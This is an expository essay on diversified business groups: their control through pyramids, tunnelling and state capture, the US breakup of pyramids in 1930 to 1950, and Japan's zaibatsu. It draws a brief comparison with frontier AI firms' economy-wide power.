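# Diversified business groups and what their history shows about AI firms and economic power

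## What a diversified business group is and how it holds power

A business group is a set of legally separate companies, often in unrelated industries, under one controlling owner, usually a family and sometimes a state. Such groups control much of the private economy in East Asia, Latin America, India and parts of continental Europe, and once did in Japan and the United States. Economists have studied them since the 1930s, largely because of what can happen when the same few people run a steel mill, a bank, an insurer and a newspaper.

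The subject matters again because frontier AI firms, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, sell one product that almost every industry can use. Such a firm can earn money from law, medicine and logistics without owning a company in any of them, and it can also enter those industries itself. Earlier firms that spanned many industries may offer lessons about AI firms, but the two expand differently. An AI firm expands through economies of scope, the savings from making several products with the same asset, in this case the model. Business groups have mostly expanded by using less specific advantages, such as access to capital, a trusted family name or good relations with a ministry.

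### Groups, conglomerates and pyramids

Each company in a diversified business group has its own board and creditors, and often its own outside shareholders. A conglomerate, by contrast, is a single company that wholly owns businesses in unrelated industries, so its shareholders all own part of the same company. The most common way to hold a group together is a pyramid, a chain in which a top company controls a second, which controls a third, each with outside shareholders. Another way is cross-shareholding, where companies own stakes in one another. In Japan's modern keiretsu, which use cross-shareholding, no single owner controls the group. The managers of the member companies together control enough of the companies' shares to prevent outsiders from taking over.

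Langlois (2010), in *Business Groups and the Natural State*, describes the typical group as a pyramid of unrelated businesses controlled by a family or a government. This description broadly fits most of the famous groups, but others are structured differently. In Chile, pyramid ties account for fewer than half of all group companies, and Samsung combines a vertical chain with cross-shareholding.

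A group's legal form determines which remedies work against it. Divestiture, the forced sale or spin-off of part of a company, shrinks a conglomerate directly. Investors can also break up a conglomerate without the state, because it is a single company and anyone who buys enough of its shares controls all of it. Selling one subsidiary of a pyramid leaves the chain of ownership above it intact, so a government has to target the chain itself by taxing the dividends that pass from company to company, limiting the number of tiers, or removing the company at the top. Structural separation, a rule that one owner may not hold two kinds of business, such as banking and industry, applies to either form.

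But rules about tiers don't affect shares with extra votes, which concentrate control inside a single company. Until 2006, Sweden's Wallenberg family held its stake in the telecoms equipment maker Ericsson partly through shares that each carried 1,000 times the votes of an ordinary share.

### The arithmetic of control

Suppose a family owns 51% of company A. A owns 51% of B, B owns 51% of C, and C owns 51% of D. Outside investors hold the rest at every level. The family picks A's board, A's board picks B's, and so on down, so the family decides everything that happens at D. Profits come back up the chain less completely, because each company is entitled to only 51% of what the one below it pays out. The family's share of D's profits is therefore

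0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.51⁴ ≈ 0.068,

or about 6.8%. The gap between the share of votes an owner commands and the share of profits the owner is entitled to is the control wedge. At D the family commands 51% of the votes, so the wedge is about 44 percentage points, and each further tier widens it.

A pyramid of companies can give a family the same share of profits as one big company would, while making the family impossible to remove. Morck, Wolfenzon and Yeung (2004), in *Corporate Governance, Economic Entrenchment and Growth*, give the example of a family with $1 billion that builds a pyramid with three tiers below the family firm. Each firm holds half of every company directly below it, plus one vote, so the family controls eight bottom companies worth $1 billion each and has a 12.5% share of their profits. If it had put the same $1 billion into a single company worth $8 billion,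 it would also have owned 12.5%, but the other shareholders could have outvoted it. Yoshisuke Aikawa, who founded the Nissan group, explained in 1934 that a capitalist who used only his family's money stayed too small and one who sold shares to the public risked losing control, while a pyramid solved both problems.

Real chains are often more extreme, because small shareholders rarely vote and a stake of 10 to 20% is usually enough to choose the board. With 10% at each of three links, the owner's profit share falls to 0.1%. Morck and Yeung, in *Enterprise Models*, follow eleven links down from the holding company of Canada's Bronfman family in the 1990s to a company called Imperial Windsor, and put the family's real stake there at 0.03%. If Imperial Windsor lost $1 million, the family lost about $300. (They print one of the stakes as 5.1%. Their result comes out only if it was 51%.)

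An owner in that position bears very little of the cost of what the company spends. A private jet flight that costs Imperial Windsor $1 million is worth taking if the family values it at more than $300. The owner also has a motive for tunnelling, which means moving value from a company in which it has a small profit share to one in which its share is larger. In the four-link chain described earlier, if D earns $1 million and keeps it, the family's part is about $68,000. If D instead overpays A by $1 million for management services, the family's part is $510,000, and the outside shareholders of B, C and D get none of it. Even a very wasteful transfer benefits the family, as long as more than about 13% of the money reaches A.

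It is hard to establish how often owners act on this motive. In South Korea, Bae, Kang and Kim studied 107 mergers between 1981 and 1997 and found that when a group company made an acquisition, its own share price typically fell while other companies in the group gained value, which fits tunnelling. A study of Indian groups by Bertrand and colleagues found that companies low in a pyramid responded less to good and bad shocks in their industry than companies near the top. Tunnelling explains the weaker response to good shocks but, as Khanna and Yafeh (2015) point out in *Business Groups in Emerging Markets*, it does not obviously explain the weaker response to bad ones. Mutual insurance inside the group might explain both. During the Asian crisis of the 1990s, some controlling owners put money into failing companies to keep them in business.

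Outsiders probably still buy the shares partly because they expect some tunnelling and pay a lower price to allow for it. On this view, which Morck and Yeung take, outside shareholders get roughly the return they bargained for. The loss falls on founders, who raise less money when they sell shares and so start fewer companies.

### Filling gaps or digging in

The economist Nathaniel Leff argued in the 1970s that groups make up for markets that work badly. Tarun Khanna and Krishna Palepu later developed the idea, and "institutional voids" became the usual name for the gaps in these markets. Where investors cannot trust published accounts, a new venture struggles to raise money, but a group can fund it from the profits of an older business. Where few schools train managers, a group trains its own and moves them between its companies. Hyundai also set up a training centre for technicians from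 the whole group. Where courts are slow, a family with a reputation to protect is a safer partner than a stranger.

Koo Cha-Kyung, chairman of the Korean group LG, described how his firm grew. It began with face cream in the late 1940s. Nobody in Korea made decent plastic caps for the jars, so the family started a plastics business, and then made combs and soap boxes to keep the plastics plant busy. Plastics led to fan blades and telephone cases, which led to electronics. Plastics also led the family into oil refining, which needed tankers. The refinery's insurance premiums came to more than half the revenue of Korea's largest insurer, so the family started an insurance company.

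Morck and colleagues accept that groups can do all this but still think them a danger in the long run. In their view, owners whom nobody can remove have good reason to protect their position. They can deny capital to possible rivals, since the group often owns the bank, and lobby against reforms that would help newcomers. Morck and colleagues call the result "economic entrenchment", in which a few families control much of the economy and institutions stay weak, which keeps those families in place. They started from a comparison of 39 countries, which found that income per person grew faster where self-made billionaires held more wealth relative to national output, and more slowly where heirs did. The growth figures cover only 1994 to 1996, too short a period to give much support to a claim about generations, and Morck and Yeung concede that slow development may produce dominant families as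 well as result from them.

Group companies in poor countries often earn more than independent ones. Leff's followers take this as a sign of good management under difficult conditions, but the higher profits could also come from groups being unusually good at extracting favours from governments.

Changes over time are more informative. In Chile, the advantage of group companies shrank over a decade of market reform. In Korea, the stock market valued group companies more highly than other companies until the early 1990s and less highly from about 1994. The institutional-voids account predicts both patterns, although Korean founders were also handing over to their sons, which could help explain the change there.

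Khanna and Yafeh's review, first published in 2007 with the subtitle "Paragons or Parasites?", is the best-known attempt to weigh the two accounts, and it finds problems with both. If groups exist to fill voids, their companies should do best where institutions are worst. Yet group companies outperformed in Israel, where courts enforce contracts fairly well, as well as in the Philippines, where they do not. Groups also did not share risk more where financial markets were weaker. The evidence on entrenchment is mixed. Only three of India's ten largest groups in 1969 were still in the top ten in 1997, but in Korea and Thailand six of the ten survived over similar periods. On India, the two sides cite the same study, by Khanna and Palepu. Khanna and Yafeh conclude from it that turnover was far too high for entrenchment, while Morck and Yeung conclude that two families, Tata and Birla, stayed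 on top from British rule until recently.

The review concludes that the answer differs by country, group and period. One practical consequence is that breaking up a group before anything else can do its work may leave that work undone. When Mexico restricted banks' lending to companies in their own groups in 1997, credit shrank and no open market took over. In *Business Groups Reconsidered*, Carney, Estrin and colleagues (2017) later suggested that the outcome depends on the state's capacity to build working markets and the groups' ability to adapt when it does.

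### Who depends on whom

State capture means that private interests shape laws and rules to their advantage, rather than only influencing how officials apply them. *Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) set out the idea, drawing on surveys of firms in former communist countries. *State Capture Matters* (Kaufmann, 2024) contrasts firms that are "takers" of the rules with firms that are "shapers" of them. For example, a firm that bribes a customs officer gets one container through the port, while a firm that gets a tariff written in its favor keeps out every competitor's containers for years. The tariff may be legal, because the people who benefit from it helped to write the law. Scholars have since widened the term to cover politicians and parties that capture the state themselves.

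Regulatory dependence, by contrast, is a firm's reliance on licences, credit, contracts or exemptions that a government can grant or withdraw. A group can capture the state and depend on it at the same time, though people often argue as if it must be one or the other. For example, a family that owns a bank might capture policy by obtaining a law that keeps foreign banks out. The bank would still operate on a licence that the finance minister could cancel, and the more of its profit came from the protective law, the more the family would stand to lose when the minister changed. Malaysia's large groups weakened considerably when the politicians who had sponsored them fell from power.

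Langlois argues that in most states through history, the right to form a large organisation that courts and officials will support has been a privilege. The ruling coalition grants it to its own members and uses it to keep them in line, so a group with this privilege depends on the state for its power and is exposed to the state for that reason. Khanna and Yafeh describe a common path in which governments first sponsor groups, which then either grow into lobbies strong enough to capture their regulators or lose favour because they have become too influential.

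The control wedge also matters for political influence, which Morck and colleagues propose depends on what an owner controls rather than what the owner owns. This seems right, since a minister worried about a factory closing will call the person who can close it, even if that person is entitled to only 6.8% of its profits. But systematic evidence is scarce, and the case rests mostly on national histories.

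### A tenth of everything

Economy-wide concentration is the share of a whole economy under one controller. Competition law deals mainly with concentration in individual markets. An authority defines a market, such as cement or car insurance, and asks whether a firm dominates it or whether a merger would reduce competition in it.

Suppose a country has twenty markets, each with sales of $10 billion a year. A specialist firm that sells 60% of the cement has sales of $6 billion, or 3% of the economy, and is likely to draw scrutiny from the competition authority. A business group that sells 10% of the goods in each of the twenty markets has sales of $20 billion, or 10% of the economy. It is more than three times the specialist's size, but its rivals make 90% of the sales in every market, so there is no ordinary antitrust case against it. If the group then enters a twenty-first market by buying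 a company there, the purchase removes no competitor from that market.

Suppose ten such groups divide up a whole economy of twenty markets, with all ten selling in each. Ten owners then decide on all the investment in the country, even though each market looks competitive on its own. Every pair of groups meets in all twenty markets, so a price cut in one can bring retaliation in the other nineteen. A new firm that needs a loan, a supplier and a distributor may find that they all belong to one or another of the ten groups. This concentration can be hard to see, as Morck and Yeung note, because hundreds of listed companies with different names may belong to a handful of groups.

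In 1996, the top fifteen families controlled corporate assets worth an estimated 84% of a year's national output in Hong Kong and 76% in Malaysia. These percentages compare a stock of assets with a yearly flow of output, so they measure scale, not the share of output the families produced. The ten largest families controlled about 4% of the stock market's value in Britain, compared with 34% in Portugal.

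There is surprisingly little evidence on whether groups also charge customers more. Khanna and Yafeh cite one study that detected little market power among French groups and another that found Japan's bank-centred groups competed hard with each other in the 1980s. In Indonesia under President Suharto, however, politically connected groups won exclusive import licences and concentration rose. A group can therefore hold a great deal of power over credit, investment and politics while its customers pay ordinary prices, and an authority that looks only at prices and market shares will miss that power. An AI firm's power could be even harder to detect this way, because its share of the market for legal services might be zero even if every law firm in a country ran on its model.

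## The United States dismantles its corporate pyramids, 1930 to 1950

Almost no large listed company in the United States controls another today. In 1932 the country had 26 business groups, whose companies held about half of all non-financial corporate assets. Most were gone by 1950. The federal government had used several tools against them at once, and economists still disagree about which ones worked.

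The groups had grown fast once the law allowed them. American courts had long held that one corporation could not own shares in another without a state's permission. New Jersey made such ownership legal for all companies in 1888, and Delaware soon did the same. Industrial trusts that feared prosecution under the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 then reorganised as holding companies, whose main business is owning shares in other companies. In 1918 Congress exempted dividends between companies from tax, so profits could pass untaxed up a chain of any length. The groups raised the money to expand during the stock market boom of the 1920s.

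The figures for 1932 come from a dataset that Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues (2013) compiled by hand for *The Great Pyramids of America*. They started with the 200 largest non-financial corporations of 1929. They then used Moody's investor manuals to trace the companies above and below each one in its chain of ownership at six dates between 1926 and 1950, for a total of 2,743. They defined a group as three or more listed companies with the same ultimate owner.

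A family or a single tycoon controlled half of the 26 groups. In the other half, including AT&T and the Pennsylvania Railroad, ownership of the top company was so dispersed that nobody controlled it. Many groups kept to one industry, usually railways or electricity, but the Du Pont, Mellon and Morgan groups were as diversified as Asian groups now. Morgan, the largest, had revenues equal to about 6.5% of national output. American groups typically held about 70% of the common shares of their listed companies, far more than the 10 to 20% that is often enough for control. To control more than their own money could buy, their owners mainly borrowed.

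### Samuel Insull's pyramid

Samuel Insull, formerly Thomas Edison's secretary, took over a small Chicago electricity company in 1892 and showed the industry how to make power cheap. He built bigger power stations, which cost less per unit to run, and his price fell from 20 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 2.5 cents in 1909. He then created a holding company, Middle West Utilities, to buy and modernise power companies outside Chicago. By the mid-1920s it served 32 states and accounted for an eighth of the country's electricity and gas. Cudahy and Henderson (2005), in *From Insull to Enron*, stress how much good this did at first. A small-town power company could not borrow as cheaply as Insull or hire engineers as good as his.

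Insull raised much of the money by selling bonds and preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and mostly carried no vote in his companies. By 1930, he controlled at least $500 million of assets with about $27 million of capital. Other estimates put his fortune at $150 million and the assets at $3 billion, which is nearly the same ratio.

A simple example shows how this increases risk. Suppose an operating company earns $6 million a year and owes $3 million of it to its bondholders and preferred shareholders. The other $3 million goes to a holding company, which owes $2 million to its own bondholders and preferred shareholders. That leaves $1 million for a second holding company, which owes $800,000, so the owner at the top receives $200,000. If the operating company's earnings rise by 10%, the owner's income quadruples to $800,000. If they fall by just 4%, the second holding company receives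 $760,000 and defaults on the $800,000 it owes. Insull's group had more layers than this example, with six below its two top companies.

Insull built those two companies to keep control. In 1928 he learned that Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier, had secretly bought several times as many shares in the Insull companies as Insull held. Insull set up a new holding company above the existing ones, and in September 1929 he set up another above that. The two also held shares in each other. In 1930 he bought Eaton out for $56 million. Chicago's banks could not lend him all of it, so he borrowed $20 million in New York and pledged shares in the two top companies as security. Meanwhile he was borrowing heavily for construction, partly because President Hoover had asked industry to keep investing through the slump.

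Electric utilities' revenues fell by only 6% in the Depression, compared with 63% for manufacturers, but Insull's pyramid still collapsed. When share prices dropped again in late 1931, he had to pledge everything the top companies owned, and the New York banks took control. In June 1932 he resigned from 85 directorships and 11 presidencies and left for Europe. He was eventually brought back, and every criminal case against him and his executives ended in acquittal.

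About 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders had money in the Insull group. By one careful count, the public held $2.65 billion of Insull securities in 1932 and had lost $638 million of it, or 24%, by 1946. Nearly all of the losses were in the holding companies and investment trusts, while the companies that ran the power stations survived.

### Utilities and their regulators

Insull knew how exposed a utility was to politicians. Chicago granted streetcar companies franchises of no more than twenty years, and the streetcar magnate Charles Yerkes faced constant extortion because some of his franchises were always about to expire. In the late 1890s the city's politicians tried to extort money from Insull too. They created a rival electricity company on paper, gave it a fifty-year franchise and waited for him to pay. But Insull had quietly acquired the exclusive right to buy from every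 American maker of electrical equipment, so the rival could not have operated. He bought the company, including its franchise, for $50,000.

From 1898 Insull campaigned for states to regulate his own industry. Each company would have a monopoly in its territory, and a state commission would set prices that covered costs plus a reasonable profit. Other utility executives thought little of the idea until towns began building their own power plants, of which there were more than 1,250 by 1906. The industry's association endorsed state regulation in 1907, and within a few years more than thirty states had passed laws for it. The rules, which Insull had helped to shape, made his companies dependent on state commissions, but he preferred that to depending on city councils.

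State commissions regulated the companies that sold electricity, but not the holding companies above them. In 1927 the Supreme Court also ruled that states could not regulate wholesale sales of power across state lines. A holding company could therefore use a form of tunnelling, charging its own operating companies inflated fees for engineering or management. Customers would bear the loss, because electricity prices had to cover the operating companies' costs.

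The industry also tried to influence public opinion. After the First World War, Insull turned Illinois's wartime propaganda office, which he had run, into a publicity office for utilities. He sold shares to customers too, partly to give voters a stake in his companies. The number of Illinois residents who owned utility securities rose from 50,000 in 1919 to nearly 500,000 in 1921, and his publicity chief said openly that this sent a message to hostile politicians.

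In 1926 Insull gave $125,000 in cash to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, who chaired the commission that regulated Insull's companies in Illinois. Insull's biographer attributes the gift to a grudge against Smith's opponent. Smith won, but the Senate refused to seat him, and in 1928 it ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the whole utility industry. The inquiry took seven years and filled 84 volumes, and Congress used its findings as the factual basis for the law that broke up the utility groups.

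The holding companies fought that law hard. Its central clause limited each group to a single connected system, and executives called it the "death sentence". Under their pressure, the House of Representatives removed the clause from its version of the bill. Pérez-González (2015) recounts in *Organizational Form and Firm Performance* that the clause became law only after a scandal, when it emerged that the companies could recover their lobbying costs from customers through electricity prices.

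### Why Roosevelt did not rely on antitrust

President Franklin Roosevelt explained his reasoning most fully in a message to Congress in April 1938. He warned that democracy was not safe if private power grew stronger than the state, and said that such power was becoming more concentrated than ever. Antitrust law was the traditional remedy, but he called the existing laws inadequate, mainly because new financial conditions had left them "powerless to cope". Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh (2020), in *Regulatory Measures to Dismantle Pyramidal Business Groups*, interpret this as a deliberate choice to go beyond ordinary antitrust enforcement, although Roosevelt also promised to spend more on such enforcement.

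Lawyers at the time thought the Clayton Act, the main federal law on mergers, did not apply to a holding company whose subsidiaries, such as power companies in Illinois and Maine, did not compete directly with each other.

Antitrust enforcement increased sharply in the 1940s but hardly touched the business groups. Kandel and colleagues found 640 federal antitrust cases in that decade, of which only 15 involved companies that belonged to groups. Four of those 15 involved listed companies, and two of the four were dismissed.

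### Three laws aimed at pyramids

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 applied only to electricity and gas. Each group could keep one connected system in one industry, such as electricity in a single region, and had to sell everything else. It could have no more than two tiers, a holding company and the operating companies beneath it. The Act also restricted loans and dividends within a group and the group's political activity. Holding companies had to register with the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforced the Act.

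Enforcement took well over a decade. Many companies refused to register until the Supreme Court upheld that requirement in 1938. The SEC then invited them to propose their own breakup plans, but most responded with reasons for keeping what they had. In 1940 the SEC began formal proceedings against the largest groups. One of them, the North American Company, took its case to the Supreme Court and lost in 1946. By the early 1950s nearly every company had complied. Typically, the main holding company disappeared and its largest connected system survived as a separate company. Shareholders received shares in some of the other businesses, and the group sold the rest. Three giant groups that had controlled about half of the country's power generation became some 45 regional, state or local companies.

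The tax on dividends between companies, also from 1935, applied to every industry. The rate started at barely 2% and reached about 14% by the early 1940s. What made it a weapon against pyramids was that it applied again at each step up the chain. Suppose $100 of profit has to pass through three parent companies to reach the owner. At the early rate, the amount that arrives is

$100 × 0.98³ ≈ $94.

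At the later rate it is

$100 × 0.86³ ≈ $64.

The owner loses $6 in the first case and $36 in the second, before paying any personal income tax. With one parent company instead of three, the loss at the higher rate would be only $14. From 1942 a parent that owned at least 85% of a subsidiary paid no tax on its dividends. A family could therefore avoid the tax by buying out most of the outside shareholders, but it then had to put up most of the capital that a pyramid was meant to raise from others.

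The Investment Company Act of 1940 covered companies whose assets were mainly shares in other companies. It limited their borrowing and required them to disclose more. It also barred them from helping to manage the companies whose shares they held or doing business with them. These restrictions would turn a controlling owner at the top of a pyramid into a passive investor. But the Act exempted holding companies in utilities and railways, along with any holding company that owned more than 50% of its subsidiaries.

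### Which law did the work

The groups shrank slowly in the late 1930s and quickly after that. Kandel and colleagues' data show 28 groups in 1940 and 18 in 1950. The number of companies in them fell from nearly 1,000 to 330, and their share of corporate assets from over 40% to about 10%. Family groups declined the most, from about half of all groups before 1940 to a quarter of those left in 1950. The pattern is the same if a group must have at least four listed companies instead of three.

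The evidence is most direct for the Act of 1935, because the SEC published the names of the companies it required to restructure. Hamdani and colleagues report that, in the final version of the study, 13% of the companies that left groups between 1937 and 1950 were on the SEC's lists. Among publicly traded companies that left, the share was 35%. The surviving utility groups had an average of four tiers in 1940 and two, the legal limit, in 1950.

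The Act can't fully explain why the groups broke up, because only eight of the 26 groups in 1932 were mainly in utilities. It affected more than those eight, since diversified groups owned utilities too. Twelve groups disappeared in the 1940s, and in five of them, including Morgan and Mellon, more than a third of the publicly listed companies were on the SEC's lists. But 65% of the publicly listed companies that left groups were not on those lists.

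The dividend tax is the obvious candidate to explain the rest, but the evidence is circumstantial because there is no published list of the companies that paid it. Dividends between companies, as a share of all dividends, peaked in 1935 and then fell to almost nothing. Between 1940 and 1950 the average stake that groups held in their companies rose from 66% to 75%, and the surviving groups had fewer tiers. The tax should have produced all of these changes. The faster disappearance of family groups is consistent with both the tax and the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, so it can't be used to tell which was responsible. Families depended on dividends coming up the chain, but Kandel and colleagues use the same fact to argue that the securities laws mattered, because those laws made tunnelling harder and families had the most to gain from it.

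Randall Morck, who co-wrote the study, had earlier argued that the tax cleared away America's groups by the end of the 1930s. Bank and Cheffins dispute this in *The Corporate Pyramid Fable* (2010). They examined SEC filings from 1936 to 1938 by companies that owned at least 10% of another company's shares, and found that few had sold their stakes after the tax came in and some had bought more. They argue that the tax was too light to matter, that pyramids had never been common outside utilities, and that the Act of 1935 dealt with the utility pyramids.

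They seem to be right about the 1930s, but their filings stop in 1938, when the rate was still low. Most of the decline came later, when the rate was several times higher. The hand-collected data count against their view of how common pyramids were, although part of the disagreement is probably about railways. Of the 26 groups in 1932, 17 ran railways or other transport and only eight owned manufacturers. Several railway groups collapsed in the 1930s without any new regulation, as trucks took their freight and the Depression cut demand.

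The evidence that the Investment Company Act helped dismantle the pyramids is weak. No group in the study appears on the SEC's lists of companies that the Act affected. Kandel and colleagues note that by 1950 the average stake in every group was above the 50% needed for exemption. But in 1940 the average was already above 50% in every group except the Pennsylvania Railroad, which was exempt anyway. The Act may have helped to prevent new pyramids, but that is harder to measure.

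The Act of 1935 clearly broke up the utility groups and the utility holdings of several other groups. The dividend tax probably caused much of the remaining breakup once the rate was high, though nobody has shown this directly. Roosevelt and his party also kept winning elections, so business leaders who might have waited for the laws to be repealed, as they had outlasted earlier reforms, eventually gave up. Progress was slow, and many American groups still existed when American officials began breaking up Japan's groups by decree after 1945.

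These figures measure the end of pyramids, but economic power may have stayed concentrated. In the study, a group disappears when it has fewer than three listed companies. A family could bring its group below that number by buying out the outside shareholders, and would still control the same businesses. The study does not establish how often this happened, or whether competition increased where groups broke up.

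### Investors, customers and repeal

Mahoney (2012) found in *The Public Utility Pyramids* that shares in both the top holding companies and their subsidiaries fell when news made the Act of 1935 more likely to pass, and rose when news made it less likely. If the pyramids had existed mainly to exploit outside shareholders, those shareholders should have welcomed the Act. Mahoney concludes that they benefited from having a controlling owner. The price movements are good evidence against the view that tunnelling outweighed everything else the holding companies did, at least as investors saw it in 1935.

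However, shareholders can lose from a law that is good for everyone else. If a holding company overcharges customers and its subsidiaries keep some of the money, ending the overcharging will lower the value of both. Investors may also have feared that forced sales in a depression would bring low prices.

Pérez-González followed 291 utility operating companies from 1937 to 1960. In 1935, 86% of them had belonged to a holding company, and by 1955 over 40% of those were independent. Groups might have sold their best or worst businesses, which would bias a simple comparison between independent companies and the rest. He therefore used the single-system rule, which forced scattered groups to sell far more than compact ones. A company with 75% of its group far from the parent was three times as likely to become independent as one with 25%.

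On this comparison, independent companies were more productive, lost less energy and had lower production costs. Their prices generally did not differ from those of other companies. But where the former parent had challenged the Act in court, prices fell sharply after independence, which suggests that some of these groups had been overcharging their customers. However, the method measures the effect of leaving a scattered group. Distant parents may have managed their companies badly, so breaking up a compact group might have brought smaller gains.

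The Act lasted seventy years. By the 1990s critics such as Geddes, in *Time to Repeal the Public Utility Holding Company Act*, wanted it repealed, though he accepted that holding companies had hidden real abuses, including inflated service contracts and property values. A tax lawyer had already argued in 1979 that rules against pyramids served purposes that no longer existed. Kandel and colleagues respond, in an earlier draft of their study, *Business Groups in the United States* (2013), that the rules may have kept pyramids from returning.

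Congress repealed the Act in 2005, which opened utilities to a much wider range of buyers. The dividend tax remained, and in 2020 Hamdani and colleagues described American listed companies as typically free-standing. Pyramids had not returned in the fifteen years after the repeal, but nobody knows whether they would if Congress repealed the dividend tax too.

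## Japan's zaibatsu and the breakups under occupation, 1870s to 1950s

Between 1946 and 1951, the occupation authorities in Japan took the country's largest business groups, called zaibatsu (roughly "financial clique"), away from the families that owned them and sold the shares to the public. At the end of the war, ten of these groups held about 35% of the paid-in capital (the money shareholders had put in) of all Japanese companies. The families never regained their position, but within twenty years many large companies belonged to groups again, this time with managers and banks in charge.

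### State factories and their buyers

The government that took power in 1868 wanted modern industry quickly, but Japan's merchant families were reluctant to build it. They lacked the capital to do it alone, and two merchant houses had lost control to outside investors they had brought in. The state therefore built shipyards, mines, textile mills and cement works itself. This cost well over ¥100 million between 1868 and 1885, when national income was around ¥400 million a year, according to Nakamura (2015) in *Economic Development and Business Groups in Asia*. Apart from a few mines, almost every state enterprise lost money. Until 1878 the government reported only their combined accounts, so nobody could see which ones lost the most. A samurai rebellion in 1877 cost about 70% of the previous year's budget. The government printed money to pay for it, inflation soared, and the government turned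 to selling the enterprises as a solution.

The government first tried to sell state enterprises under a law of 1880. It offered 14 loss-making enterprises for what it had spent on them, and almost nobody bid. In 1884 it began offering profitable mines to the highest bidder, and by 1896 it had sold 26 large enterprises. Mitsubishi, a shipping company that the Iwasaki family controlled, paid ¥459,000 for the Nagasaki shipyard, which had cost ¥1.13 million. An iron merchant paid ¥12,600 for the Kamaishi ironworks, which had cost ¥2.4 million, and by 1900 his company had 72% of the pig iron market.

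The state had spent far more on these enterprises than they were worth, so a price below what it had spent was not necessarily a gift to a well-connected family, though some of the sales were private deals. Nakamura's table of the sales shows that most of the enterprises, including the Nagasaki yard, sold for at least as much as an 1885 estimate of their value. Kamaishi sold for far less than its estimate of ¥733,000. The Mitsui family paid ¥4.6 million for the Miike coal mine, about ten times its estimate. When an earthquake wrecked one of the mine's shafts in 1889, several cabinet ministers wanted to help Mitsui, but the finance minister refused to postpone the payments.

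The sales also explain some groups better than others. Sumitomo had run a rich copper mine since 1691, and its manager distrusted the government so much that he bought nothing. Mitsui had financed the new regime in its first years and became its treasury agent in return. Morck and Nakamura (2018) note that each of the large groups contained at least one large mining company, and mining profits paid for much of their expansion into other industries.

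In this period the government needed Mitsui's money and Mitsubishi's ships, and the groups got part of their income from government contracts and subsidies. From 1875 Mitsubishi received ¥250,000 a year for carrying mail, which protected it from foreign competition. After its two main supporters in government retired, other politicians attacked the company for manipulating fares and spending shipping subsidies on other businesses.

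### The case that the groups coordinated growth

Morck and Nakamura (2007), in *Business Groups and the Big Push*, argue that the zaibatsu achieved a "big push" after the state had failed to. The economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued in 1943 that a poor country needs such a push, meaning investment in many industries at once, because each industry needs the others. For example, a firm might consider digging a coal mine next to the site of a planned steel mill. Once the mine exists, the steel company can demand cheap coal, because the mine has no other customer nearby. The mining firm foresees this and waits for the mill to be built first, while the steel company waits for the mine.

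A single owner of both the mine and the mill avoids this problem. If selling coal cheaply costs the mine ¥1 million a year and earns the mill ¥3 million, the owner orders the sale. Morck and Nakamura accept that the mine's outside shareholders would be right to call this tunnelling. In their account, a group uses tunnelling to subsidise a new industry from an old one, and the owner's control of the votes allows the group to overrule shareholders who object. They think groups did this better than a ministry because several groups competed in the same industries, so one that invested badly lost ground to the others. Treaties with Western powers also kept tariffs low, so imports could fill gaps and limit what a group could charge.

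The history of individual groups offers some support. Mitsui's textile mills needed dyes, so the group went into chemicals. Its trading company founded a shipbuilder in 1917 and bought a steelmaker in 1924 to supply the shipbuilder. Yoshisuke Aikawa of Nissan openly defended using the group's profits to cover the losses of businesses he considered important to the nation, including a car company.

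But Nakamura cites an estimate that Japan's industrial take-off was complete by 1914 at the latest, and possibly by 1900, whereas Mitsui's most intensive diversification began only in the early 1910s. Morck and Nakamura themselves wrote in an earlier history, *A Frog in a Well Knows Nothing of the Ocean* (2005), that extensive diversification had to wait until after the First World War. The groups could therefore have coordinated the growth of the 1920s and 1930s, but probably not much of the take-off. The state's own push may also have achieved more than its accounts suggest. Yamamura (1977) argued that government arsenals and shipyards did much to adopt foreign technology and spread it to private firms.

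Tang (2009), in *Technological Leadership and Late Development*, tested the related belief that the zaibatsu led Japan into new technology. Few financial records survive from before 1900, so he used corporate genealogies, which trace modern companies back through their mergers and acquisitions, including acquisitions of failed firms. He identified 1,478 cases of private firms entering an industry between 1868 and 1912, and checked which firm entered each industry first. Zaibatsu were first in 12 of the 109 industries that private firms started.

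That is a small share of the total, but the zaibatsu made only 32 of the entries. They were first in 38% of the industries they entered, compared with 7% for independent firms. Tang then allowed for changes in the economy over time and separated industries that needed technology new to Japan from those that could adapt technology already used in another Japanese industry. A typical zaibatsu was 40 percentage points more likely than a typical independent firm to be first in industries that could adapt existing technology, but 15 points less likely in those that needed new technology. The zaibatsu had no detectable advantage in either kind of industry among those that started after 1888.

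Thirty-two entries is a small number to draw conclusions from, and the method counts a small workshop the same as a large mine. Tang also left out enterprises founded by the state, so his figures are of little use for judging the effect of the asset sales. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the zaibatsu were Japan's technological pioneers. They weaken the argument about coordination less, since a group can coordinate investment without being first in any industry. That argument remains plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

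### Party money, a bank panic and a murder

In the 1920s party leaders usually formed Japan's governments, and elections were expensive. Mitsui was close to the Seiyukai party and Mitsubishi to its main rival, the Kenseikai. Takaaki Kato, the Kenseikai leader who was prime minister from 1924 to 1926, had married a daughter of Mitsubishi's founder.

The Suzuki group tried to do without political friends. It had begun in sugar, and by 1915 its foreign trade was larger than Mitsui's. Its manager, Naokichi Kaneko, refused to pay politicians. He also refused to sell many shares to outsiders, because he didn't want anyone to interfere with his control. Instead, he borrowed from the Bank of Taiwan, which had special privileges from the government. By the end of 1926 Suzuki owed the bank ¥379 million, and loans to the group made up 72% of the bank's lending.

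Many of these debts were bills that the government had agreed to support after the Tokyo earthquake of 1923. When parliament debated in early 1927 who should bear the losses, Suzuki hired lobbyists, whose clumsy campaign drew attention to the group's finances. The Bank of Taiwan stopped lending to Suzuki, and the group collapsed on April 2. The cabinet fell on April 17 after failing to rescue the bank, which closed the next day and set off a nationwide panic. Mitsui and Mitsubishi bought the most promising of Suzuki's companies.

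One industrialist of the time blamed the collapse mainly on Kaneko's refusal to bribe anyone. Better connections might have given Suzuki more time, but its borrowing is a more convincing explanation. Three other groups whose banks lent mostly to the groups' own companies failed at about the same time. The Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo banks, which survived, made only 10 to 20% of their loans inside their groups.

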